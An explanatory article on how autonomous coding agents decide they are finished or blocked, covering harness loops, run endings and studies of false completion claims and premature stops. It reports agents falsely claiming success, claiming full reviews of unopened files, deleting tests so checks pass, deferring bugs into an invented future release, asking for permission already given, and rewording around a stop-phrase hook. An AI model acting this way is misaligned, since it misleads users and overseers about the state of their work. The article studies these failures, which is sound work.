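# When an autonomous agent may say it is finished or stuck: completion claims, blocked reports and minimum attempts

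## How an agent's run ends and how its report can be wrong

An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, without waiting for a person after each one. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two such agents for software work. An agent works for minutes or hours, then stops and reports either that the task is complete or that something prevents further progress. Either report can be wrong, and a user who was away while the agent worked has little other information about the run.

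The two main parts of such a system are the model, a language model that takes in and produces text, and the harness, the software around the model. The harness gives the model tools, runs the actions the model requests, starts each stretch of work and decides when the run ends. The model writes the report, and the harness either accepts it or sends the model back to work.

### One run, step by step

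Suppose a developer opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase. Before anyone merges it, a server runs two automatic checks, a test suite and a trial deployment to a staging server. Both fail, and the developer tells an agent to make all the checks pass.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex handles an instruction, and other agents use the same basic loop. The harness combines the instruction with a list of available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a message for the user or requests a tool call, naming an action for the harness to perform. After a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, so the model can use the result in its next step.

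In the pull-request example, the first tool call fetches the list of checks and the second fetches the log of the test suite. One test has timed out, and it covers code that the pull request does not touch. The model requests a rerun and the test passes, but it fails on a second rerun. Programmers call such a test flaky because its result changes between runs of the same code. The agent can, for example, look for the timing fault behind the failures and repair it.

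The deployment check's log, however, shows that the deployment script found no credential, the secret key it needs to log in to the staging server. The agent searches its environment and finds no key either. The key may be missing by design. In Codex's cloud version, according to OpenAI's glossary of Codex terms, a "secret" is an encrypted value that setup scripts can use and that the system removes before the agent begins. The developer has to supply the credential or run the deployment themselves.

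A turn is one stretch of agent work, from an input to the point where the model stops and hands back control. It ends when the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools, and nothing in this loop tests whether the task is done. The model's closing message may summarize finished work or ask the user a question. The model could have stopped after reading the first log, with a correct diagnosis of the flaky test and an offer to look into it, and the basic loop would have ended the same way as if every check had passed.

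In a conversation this does little harm, because a person reads the message and replies. Over a long task, replying each time becomes tedious. OpenAI's user guide *Using Goals in Codex* lists messages people otherwise type after every turn, such as "Keep going" and "Now check the tests." If the objective is still open when a turn ends, a harness can start another turn, called a continuation turn, without waiting for the user. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), Armin Ronacher, a programmer who writes about coding agents, distinguishes the inner agent loop, where the model calls tools until it produces an answer, from an outer loop, where the harness decides whether that "was actually the end".

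### The Ralph loop

In a crude early version of the outer loop, Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, wrapped a coding agent in a single line of shell script. He named the technique after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. His blog post *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* gives the script as `while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`. It feeds a file of instructions to the agent, waits for the agent to exit, and feeds it the same file again. Each pass starts with a fresh context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), so progress has to be saved outside the model, in the code and in a to-do list on disk. Huntley has the agent pick one item from the list per pass.

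Accounts of when Huntley presented the Ralph technique differ by a few weeks. In *A Brief History of Ralph* (2026), Dex Horthy dates the meetup where Huntley presented it to 19 June 2025 and the blog post to July. In an interview that LinearB published, Huntley dated the idea to February and the meetup to July. Both men describe the same evening, with Huntley two hours late and about fifteen people in the room. Horthy's date is probably more accurate because he gives the exact day.

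Huntley's script has no test for completion. The condition after `while` is always true, so the loop runs until somebody stops it. Huntley writes that the to-do list eventually runs out or the agent goes completely off track, and that what to do then is a matter of taste. Horthy once left a Ralph loop running on a refactoring job, came back six hours later, found that the agent claimed to be finished, and stopped the loop by hand.

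Products then added a way for the loop to stop by itself. In December 2025 Anthropic released a Ralph plugin for Claude Code built on a stop hook, which is code that the harness runs whenever the agent is about to stop. Horthy was disappointed with it, because he saw the point of Ralph as cutting work into small pieces with separate context windows, and running forever as incidental. Wider adoption came in spring 2026. On 30 April Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, described the new /goal command as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. The user sets a goal, and Codex keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or has used up its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. According to a guide by the vendor Inventive HQ, Claude Code introduced its own /goal command in a release on 11 May. Nous Research has also built a goal loop into its Hermes Agent, and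 credits Codex's guidance for part of the design. Codex and Claude Code both continue the loop in the same session, so they keep Ralph's persistence but not the fresh context windows that Horthy cared about.

### Five ways for a run to end

A run under this kind of harness can end because the task is complete, the agent is blocked, the budget has run out, the user has paused the run, or an error has stopped it. OpenAI's guide lists four statuses for a goal in Codex: active, paused, complete and budget-limited. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)*, a reading of the program's source code, adds blocked and usage-limited.

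Only two endings, complete and blocked, depend on a judgement about the task. In Codex the working model makes that judgement, while Claude Code uses a separate model, called an evaluator. The evaluator reads the conversation after each turn and, according to Anthropic's documentation, returns one of three verdicts: not yet met, met, or impossible.

Harnesses also differ in what they do after a negative judgement. According to LangChain's reference for Deep Agents Code, a blocked goal is unfinished and still actionable, and only "complete" is final. In Claude Code, an "impossible" verdict clears the goal and records a failure. LangChain's treatment fits the missing credential better, because the task is still possible. The agent can't finish it alone, but the developer can add the key in a minute and the agent can then carry on.

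A pause comes from the user and carries no information about the work. The developer may have paused the run to go to lunch.

An error here means a failure of the system that runs the agent. Claude Code clears the goal when a turn fails for a reason the user has to fix. Anthropic lists four such reasons: a failed login, an exhausted credit balance, a conversation too long to compress, and an unavailable model. After a dropped connection or an overloaded server, Claude Code retries up to three times and then pauses. These errors are easy to confuse with obstacles in the agent's work. If Claude Code cannot log in to Anthropic's servers, no model is running, so the harness has to act. But when a deployment script fails to log in to a staging server, the model receives the error message as ordinary tool output and has to work out what it means and whether it can do anything about it.

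A run can also end because the budget runs out. OpenAI states that reaching a budget limit is not the same as completing the objective, and Shi gives an example. An agent has to bring the response time of a checkout page below 120 milliseconds. The response time starts at 180 milliseconds, and the agent gets it down to 130 before the budget runs out. The agent has made five-sixths of the reduction needed to reach 120, but the goal is still unmet.

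Running out of token budget does not show that the agent could not have finished the task, either. When the pull-request run uses up its tokens, the checks may have turned green on the very last tool call, before the model could report it. The flaky test may still be failing, with a repair half written. Or every check may pass except the deployment, which needs a credential that the agent could not get by using more tokens. The harness records the same ending in all three cases, but a larger budget would have finished the job only in the second. This is a good reason for OpenAI's instruction that Codex stop substantive work at the limit and summarize progress, blockers and the next useful step. Without that summary, the user learns very little about the pull request beyond how many tokens the agent used.

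A run that stops at its limit can be mistaken for one that achieved its goal. Anthropic suggests limiting a Claude Code run by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the goal. Read literally, the condition "all checks pass or stop after 20 turns" is true at turn 20 even if checks are still failing. An evaluator that read it this way would return "met", and the transcript would show the goal as achieved.

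### The true state and the report

Whether a report is right depends on the state of the work when the agent makes it. The task may be done, unfinished but open to progress with the means and permissions the agent has, or unfinished and stuck until someone outside helps. The agent can report that the task is complete, report that it is blocked, or make neither claim and keep working. The table shows each combination of state and report, using the pull request as the example.

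| True state | Agent reports "complete" | Agent reports "blocked" | Agent keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Done: all checks pass | Correct completion claim | Mistaken report: the developer looks for an obstacle to finished work | Needless continuation: the agent goes on changing code that already passes |
| Not done, but the agent can advance it: the flaky test still fails | False success: the agent claims green checks while the test is red | False block: the agent hands the developer a test that it could have repaired | Correct: the agent investigates and repairs the test |
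| Not done, and only outside help can advance it: the credential is all that is missing | False success: the agent claims green checks although the deployment never ran | Correct blocked report: the agent names the missing credential | Continuing in vain: the agent runs the deployment again and again without the key |

False success is a completion claim made when the files or the system show that the task is not done. It appears twice in the table, and the two cases need different treatment. If the flaky test is still failing, a harness that rejects the claim and starts a continuation turn may well get the work finished. The right correction for the missing credential is a blocked report, because rejecting the claim would send the agent back to a task it cannot finish.

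A false block is a blocked report about an obstacle that the agent could have got past by itself. It is one form of premature stop, which means ending work that could still have been advanced. Another is false success, when the agent claims to have finished such work. An agent can also stop early without claiming to be finished or stuck, for instance by ending its turn with a progress summary and an offer to continue. A harness that starts continuation turns will then continue the run, but one that returns control after every turn leaves the pull request failing its checks until the developer comes back and types "keep going".

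Wrongly continuing is harder to notice than wrongly stopping, because the agent looks busy. Huntley calls it "overbaking" when a Ralph loop runs too long, and Horthy recalls the accompanying example, in which software acquired support for post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers) that nobody had asked for. An agent with nothing left to do can thus waste tokens and may also alter work that was fine.

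Continuing in vain is harder to recognize, because the same behaviour is often right. OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a page of suggested uses, recommends goals for "deployment retry loops". Retrying makes sense if the deployment failed because a server was briefly overloaded, but if the agent lacks a credential, every retry will fail in the same way. Claude Code has a safeguard against unproductive loops, which returns control to the user after several turns in a row without tool use. It doesn't stop an agent that reruns the deployment script every turn, because each rerun counts as tool use.

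A harness receives the agent's report directly but has to infer the true state, so a rule meant for one row of the table can also apply in another. Codex's three-turn rule, for example, makes the agent keep trying for a while before it may report that it is blocked. This leads to useful work on the flaky test, where the agent isn't really blocked, but wastes turns on the credential, where the report would have been correct. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how often agents give up in each situation, and on how bad a few wasted turns are compared with interrupting the user unnecessarily.

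## False claims of completion

A false success is a mismatch between a completion claim and the state of the work, whatever the model took to be true.

### Lies, mistakes and narrower claims

False success differs from lying because its definition leaves out what the model believes. An agent that writes "all checks pass" just after reading a log with a failed test may be lying, while one that misread the log has made an honest mistake. In both cases the pull request fails its checks and the developer needs the same correction. Calling the first case a lie would require showing what the model had registered when it wrote the sentence, which is rarely possible from a transcript.

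An agent can also misreport its work without any false success. Suppose it repairs the flaky test, never runs it, and reports fifty clean runs. If the repair works, the completion claim is true, but the agent invented the fifty runs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) say that an agent overclaims when its final response reports work that its own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. They check the claim against the transcript, whereas false success requires a check against the files or the system.

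Sometimes the claim is true of a smaller task than the one the user set. The agent repairs the flaky test and writes "Done, the tests pass now", while the deployment check is still failing. This is an honest progress report if the agent adds that the deployment lacks a credential. But if it presents the repaired test as the whole job, the developer will act as though every check had passed, so this is a false success. Smyth and colleagues have a similar category, omission, for responses that don't disclose a gap in the work but don't explicitly deny it either. They count omissions and explicit overclaims together as misleading.

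An agent might also turn the checks green by deleting the flaky test or rerunning it until it passes. The state then matches the literal instruction, so comparing the agent's claim with the state reveals no discrepancy. To detect that the agent exploited the test, someone has to look at how the checks became green. If the instruction had been to repair the test, deleting it and reporting success would be an ordinary false success.

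A completion claim is harder to judge when all tests pass but none covers the requirement. Suppose a developer asks for an export function that handles accented names, and no test contains one. If the export garbles "Zoë", the agent's claim to have finished is a false success that the tests miss. The claim is true if the export happens to work, but the agent still had no good grounds for making it. Any measured rate of false success therefore depends on how much of the task the measuring program checks.

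Agents also hedge, as in "this should work now". If an agent says this without a caveat and hands the work back as finished, the user has to treat it as a completion claim, even though the agent could later defend it as only a prediction. It is a false success when the fix doesn't work. If the agent adds "but I could not run the tests", the user learns what remains to check. A harness that requires a formal status avoids part of the problem, since the agent must either mark the goal complete or leave it open.

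### False success in service and app tasks

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success in two collections of published agent runs. The first comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent can change bookings, orders and accounts through tools, and a program checks whether the final state matches the one the task required. Advani collected 9,876 runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of them failed.

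Advani identified the claims by searching the closing message of each failed run for two sets of phrases, one signaling completion ("successfully", "has been") and the other signaling failure or a handover ("I cannot", "shall I proceed"). A message that matched only the first set counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an honest failure. Messages that matched both sets, or neither (as with "This should work now"), counted as ambiguous.

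| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

A human reader agreed with the phrase-based labels in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases, but the labels cover quite different errors. If an agent wrote "your refund has been processed", the run counts as a false success whether the agent refunded the wrong amount or sent no refund at all. The task is not done in either case, but refunding the wrong amount looks much more like an honest mistake.

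These percentages are shares of failed runs. The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs. A user who has just read "done" wants to know what share of completion claims are false, which would be about 7% if every successful run also ended in a completion claim. The count leaves out runs that reached the right state by the wrong means. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that 27 to 78% of the reported successes on tau-bench, the benchmark's predecessor, contained procedural violations such as skipped policy checks.

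The share of failures that were false successes differed widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model that writes out long reasoning before it acts. Advani read that model's reasoning and found explanations of why the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also act on the system and verify its state, which may be why false success was so rare there. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes.

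The second collection comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out personal tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. An agent finishes by writing a status, "success" or "fail", to a database, so Advani did not need to interpret any prose. Separate tests check the state of the apps. In 75.8% of the failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had written "success".

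That figure covers only some of the failed runs. The published collection holds 8,190 runs by four agent designs, and Advani dropped two of the designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. Advani also dropped runs that stopped without writing any status, including 1,042 by the two remaining designs. Of the 1,879 failed runs that were left, 1,425 had the status "success" and 454 had the status "fail". If the 1,042 runs without a status count as failures too, the share of false success falls to about 49%.

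Advani's status counts imply that about 71% of the two designs' 2,014 "success" reports were false, while all 454 of their "fail" reports were correct. A harness could have relied on these agents' failure reports, but rarely on their success reports. However, the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence about agents in use now.

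False success made up a larger share of failures on easier tasks. Among failures with an explicit status, it accounted for 88.2% at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the highest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. On hard tasks the pattern reversed, with 51 calls compared with 34. Agents seem to have declared easy tasks finished after a brief look, and hard ones after a long and fruitless search. Users won't necessarily see more false successes on easy tasks, because agents may fail at them less often.

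The share also varied by app, at 94.5% for Spotify tasks and 65.2% for Amazon tasks. Advani's explanation is that Amazon tasks require a concrete change, such as placing an order, while music tasks mostly involve looking things up, where an agent that has changed nothing can still plausibly claim to be finished.

### Why model judges missed false success

A common way to catch such failures is to have a second model read the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on 295 of the tau2-bench runs, and scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions.

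Confident wording explains part of this. Advani compared the judges' scores for false successes and honest failures. The task failed in both groups, so a judge that tracked the state of the database would score them about equally. Instead, the judges rated the honest failures as much more likely to have failed. They recognized the failure when an agent wrote "I'm unable to process this refund", but believed an agent that falsely claimed to have issued one. Removing the closing message helped only a little, however. Sonnet 4.5 improved from 0.58 to 0.64, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse.

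A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data, so the runs did contain usable evidence. Reviewers who checked the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge, but half of the runs they checked would be false alarms.

Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence that they failed. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task, and the test set contained only false successes and honest failures. The right answer was always "no", so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5. The tau2-bench result is more reliable. It matters for harnesses such as Claude Code, whose evaluator also judges from a conversation, although today's evaluators may do better than Sonnet 4.5, the newest model Advani tested.

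### Reaching a goal and reporting it

An agent may finish a task and fail to notice, and an ordinary success rate often can't distinguish this from failing at the task. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a benchmark called VIGIL to separate the two. A model controls a simulated robot in a house and sees only through the robot's camera. It can move, look around, handle objects and submit a report, which ends the episode. It receives no signal that an action worked. The 1,000 episodes cover eight kinds of task, from pointing at a visible object to fetching something from behind an obstacle. *From Language to Action* (2026), another study of simulated robots, likewise compares a model's assessment of its own success with the simulator's record.

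Chen and colleagues give each episode two scores. World completion, W, is 1 if the hidden state of the house meets the goal at the end. Benchmark success, B, is 1 only if W is 1 and the agent submitted a report that matches the state. The difference between the averages of W and B is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but didn't correctly report it. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but their benchmark success was 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL kept moving around after it had finished, and in 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal, it never submitted a report.

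False reports of success need to be counted separately because an agent gets 0 on both scores whether it falsely reports success or honestly reports failure. The full comparison covers 20 models, and for ten of them Chen and colleagues examined how far the task had advanced when the agent falsely reported success. Depending on the model, 65 to 88% of these reports came at zero progress, meaning that no measured part of the goal had advanced. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, made 650 false-success reports in 1,000 episodes, 88% of them at zero progress.

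An agent that made zero progress may still have turned around several times, or clicked on the wrong object and taken it for the right one. Chen and colleagues note that an agent might misjudge the state of the house or might use the report as a default way to end the episode, and that they cannot tell which from its behaviour alone. For most of these reports, though, the figure rules out that the agent had nearly finished and treated that as success. False-success reports above three-quarters progress were rare or absent.

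When agents correctly reported completion, they did so on average only 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal. These averages exclude episodes without a correct report, such as InternVL's 201 silent episodes. Agents that did not recognize a finished task often continued until the step limit.

A coding agent gets more feedback than VIGIL's robot because its commands usually return output and error messages. VIGIL's rates therefore do not apply to software work, but a benchmark for coding agents could use the same two separate scores to distinguish needless continuation from failure.

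### Current coding agents and system cards

Smyth and colleagues tested models from 2026, most of them in the harnesses that customers use, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents had to review a set of files, for instance to audit a billing service for security problems, and say how they had scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in the files and recorded which files the agents opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if a single line unique to it appeared in a tool's output.

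Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs the response was misleading: 52.8% explicitly claimed a full review, and 27.5% did not mention the unopened files. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus 5's misleading responses explicitly claimed a full review, while most of Grok 4.6's just did not mention the unopened files.

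Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Some of these reviews may still have been good enough, but a developer who relied on such a claim would often have shipped a defect in a file that nobody had read. Smyth and colleagues made the file sets demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent tasks.

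Developers now report on false completion claims in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that in an automated audit of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. It also calls the model less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because the model more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false. Earlier cards describe a similar trend. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists large reductions in misleading claims about the model's own actions. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi concludes from that model's card that honesty improved most in agent work. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming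 success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic, according to Smyth and colleagues.

According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. In outside tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough and both numbers can be right. A low rate on a developer's own test evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate on long, tedious reviews.

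### Proposed causes

The usual explanation for false completion claims is that training rewards confident, successful-looking answers. Smyth and colleagues argue that doing the work takes more effort as tasks get harder or more tedious, while claiming to have done it stays easy. If a model scores lower for admitting a gap than for claiming completeness, training will push it towards claiming completeness. They acknowledge that they did not test this, but they report that OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

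OpenAI responded by training models on infeasible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed full coverage in 48.4% of incomplete file-review runs. This is not a clean test of the remedy, because the reviews were feasible and there was no version of GPT-5.6 without the earlier intervention to compare with. Smyth and colleagues also suggest an explanation that doesn't require the models to have fooled a grader. If training tasks were so easy that models always did what they reported, the models would not have learned from training to distinguish finishing a task from reporting it finished.

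Graders that see only the final message would make the problem worse, since they cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing summary. Advani's experiment shows that model judges give credit for confident wording even when they can see the whole run, so showing a grader more of the run may not be enough. The experiment does not test whether training against a grader that sees only the final message produces agents that make false claims. A direct test would train two copies of an agent, one with a grader that reads the message and one with a grader that inspects the system, and compare their reports.

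Some false claims may arise because the agent never looks at the current state. In AppWorld runs that ended in false success, the agent typically read a lot of data and then declared the task finished without changing anything. This correlation doesn't show whether a final check would have changed the claim. Chen and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by telling the robot after each action whether an object was out of reach and whether something blocked its path. Gemini 3.1 Pro's false reports fell by 9.2 percentage points, and its benchmark success rose by 13. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its benchmark success rose by less than one because it more often ran out of steps without reporting. GPT-5.4's false reports hardly changed. The signals covered individual actions, not the goal, so the experiment tested only part of the explanation.

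An agent can also misreport the state of an object it can see. In one kind of VIGIL task, the robot only has to say whether a visible object is, for example, open or closed. GPT-5.4 had the object in view at the end of 92.8% of these episodes but reported correctly in 72.0%.

Lost context may also cause false claims of completion. In a long run, early instructions and results may drop out of the context window, leaving the agent with no record that a file remains unread. Smyth and colleagues chose file sets that fit within every model's context window, and false claims still occurred, so a window too small for the files can't be the main cause in their tests. They did not vary context length, so their tests don't show whether long runs make the problem worse.

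They also tested subagents, helper agents to which the main agent delegates part of the work. The main agent may see a helper's summary without seeing everything the helper read. When delegation was required, agents opened every file more often, but a larger share of the Claude models' remaining incomplete reviews were misleading. For the GPT models, that share stayed at or near 100% with or without helpers. The Claude result would make sense if the main agent accepted its helpers' reports without checking them. In its card for Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

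## Stopping before the work is done

An agent can stop prematurely, while it could still advance the work, without saying anything false, so comparing its message with the files is not enough to catch a premature stop. Someone also has to work out what the agent could have done next and whether the user wanted it done.

### Four forms and the stops they resemble

The simplest way to stop early is to finish one stage and wait for instructions. In the pull-request example, the developer asked for passing checks, but the agent diagnoses the flaky test, reports the diagnosis and ends its turn. The same message would be right if the developer had asked to see the diagnosis before any repair.

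An agent can also ask for permission it already has, as in "Should I go ahead and repair the test?" *Prompt discipline is engineering infrastructure* (2026), an essay on instructing coding agents, calls such questions "decision costumes". The agent recommends an action and then asks whether to carry it out or postpone it. The user has to make the same decision twice, even though the question seems deferential.

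An agent does have good reason to stop and ask before an irreversible step. Suppose the repair turns out to need a database migration, which restructures data that other developers' code relies on. The instruction to make the checks pass does not clearly cover that. Junction Panel, a product blog about coding agents, treats migrations, release files and changes to shared branches as points where stopping is right, and warns that people hesitate to interrupt a run that is already 80 percent done. Asking is safer because an unapproved migration may lose data, while an unneeded question only requires a reply from the developer.

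Sometimes the agent keeps working but dismisses a problem as out of scope or postpones it. In a first-person account published by O'Reilly, a developer asked a model what it meant by "carry-forward", its label for postponed work. The model replied that it had been inventing a "phantom future release" to defer work into. Within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 code-review findings in the same way, and the next morning it proposed shipping with seven known bugs. Leaving a problem alone can also be good practice if the user's goal doesn't require the fix. An agent that notices a billing bug while repairing the flaky test should probably mention it and move on, because the developer may not want billing changes in that pull request.

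Finally, an agent may treat an obstacle it could overcome as final. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried a strong pretrained model for restoring images, saw it hang, and concluded that such models were impractically slow on that graphics processor. The hang came from the remains of processes the agent had killed, as it had noted at one point in its log. The agent continued the run but delivered weaker models that it had trained itself. If an agent instead tells the user that it cannot continue because of such an obstacle, the result is a false block. The report on the missing staging credential may read much the same, but the agent cannot get past that obstacle.

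### Definitions in two taxonomies

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into ten modes, three of which concern when a run continues or ends. In premature termination, the agent stops before the task is fully complete. In a termination miss, the agent continues past completion, like the simulated robots that kept moving after they had reached their goal. In a step loop, the agent repeats earlier steps without justification, for example by rerunning the deployment without the key.

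Taken literally, Bi and colleagues' definition of premature termination also covers an agent that leaves a task incomplete because only the developer can supply the credential. This matters little in their test set, AgentErrata, because they built it by injecting faults, such as an early stop, into runs that had succeeded, so every task was feasible for the agent that attempted it. But the definition would be too broad for a harness to use as a rule for rejecting stops.

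These faults are hard to detect automatically, even when researchers have planted them. Bi and colleagues' diagnostic tool converts a run into a graph of steps, records each step's purpose and outcome, and has a language model check for each failure mode separately. It then picks the failure that best explains the bad result. Its accuracy on AgentErrata ranged from 28% to 54% across all kinds of failure. GPT-5.1, the best model they tried without this structure, reached 18% on their attribution data.

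*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an older taxonomy, reviews 55 studies and lists 36 kinds of exception, grouped by the part of the system in which they arise. "Stopping Too Early" belongs to task flow and can arise while the agent reasons and plans or while it executes the plan. For example, an agent may plan only the diagnosis and stop once that is done, or it may plan the whole repair and give up when a command fails. A rule that requires more attempts after an error would catch the agent that gave up, but not the one whose plan was too short.

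### Agents on 100 research tasks

Fei and colleagues recently counted how often agents stopped prematurely in 800 long runs. They built 100 tasks from published scientific papers in seven fields. Each agent received the state of earlier research and an unresolved question, but not the paper's findings, and had to work through six stages without human help: planning, literature search, experiments, analysis, writing and a review of its own report. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, and the runs averaged 92 steps.

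A judge agent running Claude Opus 5 then examined each run's log, code, data and report, and labelled the failures using a list of 45 patterns. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, its agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that read only the transcript, in a single call, reached 0.53.

The judge found clear premature termination in 129 runs, or 16.1%, and qualified signs of it in another 108. It was only the 33rd most frequent of the 45 patterns. Fei and colleagues define it as giving up "at the first sign of execution friction", but the agent in their own example had met no obstacle. Qwen3.7-Max, running in Claude Code, stopped after about 65 seconds and four rounds of output. It wrote a hypothesis, an alternative it rejected, and a description of what would refute the hypothesis. Without running any experiment,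 it then announced that it had completed the first stage and was "Ready for your next instruction."

Other runs ended similarly but received different labels. In one, Qwen3.7-Max started its forecasting models in the background, promised to check the results and asked what the user wanted it to focus on next. Nobody was there to answer, and the harness killed the job. The judge labelled this a failure to interact with the environment, a pattern it found in 96 runs. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 started training a model and ended its turn, assuming a scheduled wake-up would bring it back. The system shut down before training finished, so the agent delivered no predictions, and the judge recorded a delivery failure.

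The 16.1% figure therefore does not measure the rate of premature stops in the sense used here. Adding the other two categories would not give that rate either, because they also include unrelated faults, such as malformed files, and one run can have several labels. The examples suggest that some of these stops depend on the harness. The agent that had only a hypothesis was waiting for an instruction, which a continuation turn would have supplied.

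Far more often, in 660 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a severe flaw during its own review and delivered the work without fixing it. One agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. In its review, the agent called the headline result "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken little work. Agents also cut individual stages short and carried on with the run. The judge found shallow literature searches in 439 runs, including one where the agent failed to find energy data for argan oil and substituted figures for rapeseed and coconut.

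The opposite error was also common. In 162 runs (20.2%), the agent persisted on a dead-end path when it should have changed its plan. Slightly fewer runs had established premature terminations. This suggests that agents don't mostly need pushing to continue, since many in this study needed to return to a problem they had already found or try something else.

These frequencies are quite uncertain. All runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that this pressure may have contributed to early stops, since they did not compare the stops with the remaining budget. They also give no error rate for individual patterns, and they are less confident in the group that includes premature termination because it requires judging the agent's reasoning. They attribute the failures to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness.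 But six of the eight used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so the comparison cannot cleanly separate the model's effect from the harness's.

### The log in Claude Code issue 42796

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD filed a complaint in Claude Code's public issue tracker (issue 42796), according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She had analysed 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, and concluded that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. Her evidence included a log of stops that a script had flagged.

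The script was a stop hook. According to Anthropic's documentation, a stop hook can inspect the data that Claude Code passes to it and return a decision. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion*, a technical guide that reproduces figures from the issue, calls the script stop-phrase-guard.sh and describes this kind of hook as phrase detection. Such a script searches the agent's text for listed phrases and counts a match as an event. The guide reports 173 events in 17 days, about ten a day, but its categories add up to only 149. The categories, counts and phrases in the table below come from Knowledge Space, and the last column adds a situation in which the same words would be appropriate.

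| Category | Events | Example phrase | When the phrase would be appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership dodging | 73 | "not caused by my changes" | The agent found a bug that the task does not require it to fix |
| Permission-seeking | 40 | "should I continue?" | The next step is a database migration |
| Premature stopping | 18 | "good stopping point" | The user asked for one stage at a time |
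| Known-limitation labelling | 14 | "known limitation" | The user has already accepted the limitation |
| Session-length excuses | 4 | "continue in a new session" | The user gives each piece of work a fresh context window, as in a Ralph loop |

The category names imply that the agent was at fault, but matching a phrase cannot establish that. In the pull-request example, the flaky test covers code that the developer did not change, so an agent that says so is telling the truth. Its stop is premature only if it then leaves the test unrepaired. To find what share of the 173 events were premature stops, someone would have to read the sessions and decide what the agent could still have done.

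The log also misses stops that use other words. Knowledge Space reports that when a hook blocks "pre-existing", the model writes that the problem belongs in a separate refactor, and when the hook blocks that too, the model defers the problem to a future session. Such rewording could make the count too low, because the list may not include the new phrase, or too high, because the agent may trigger the hook several times during one attempt to stop.

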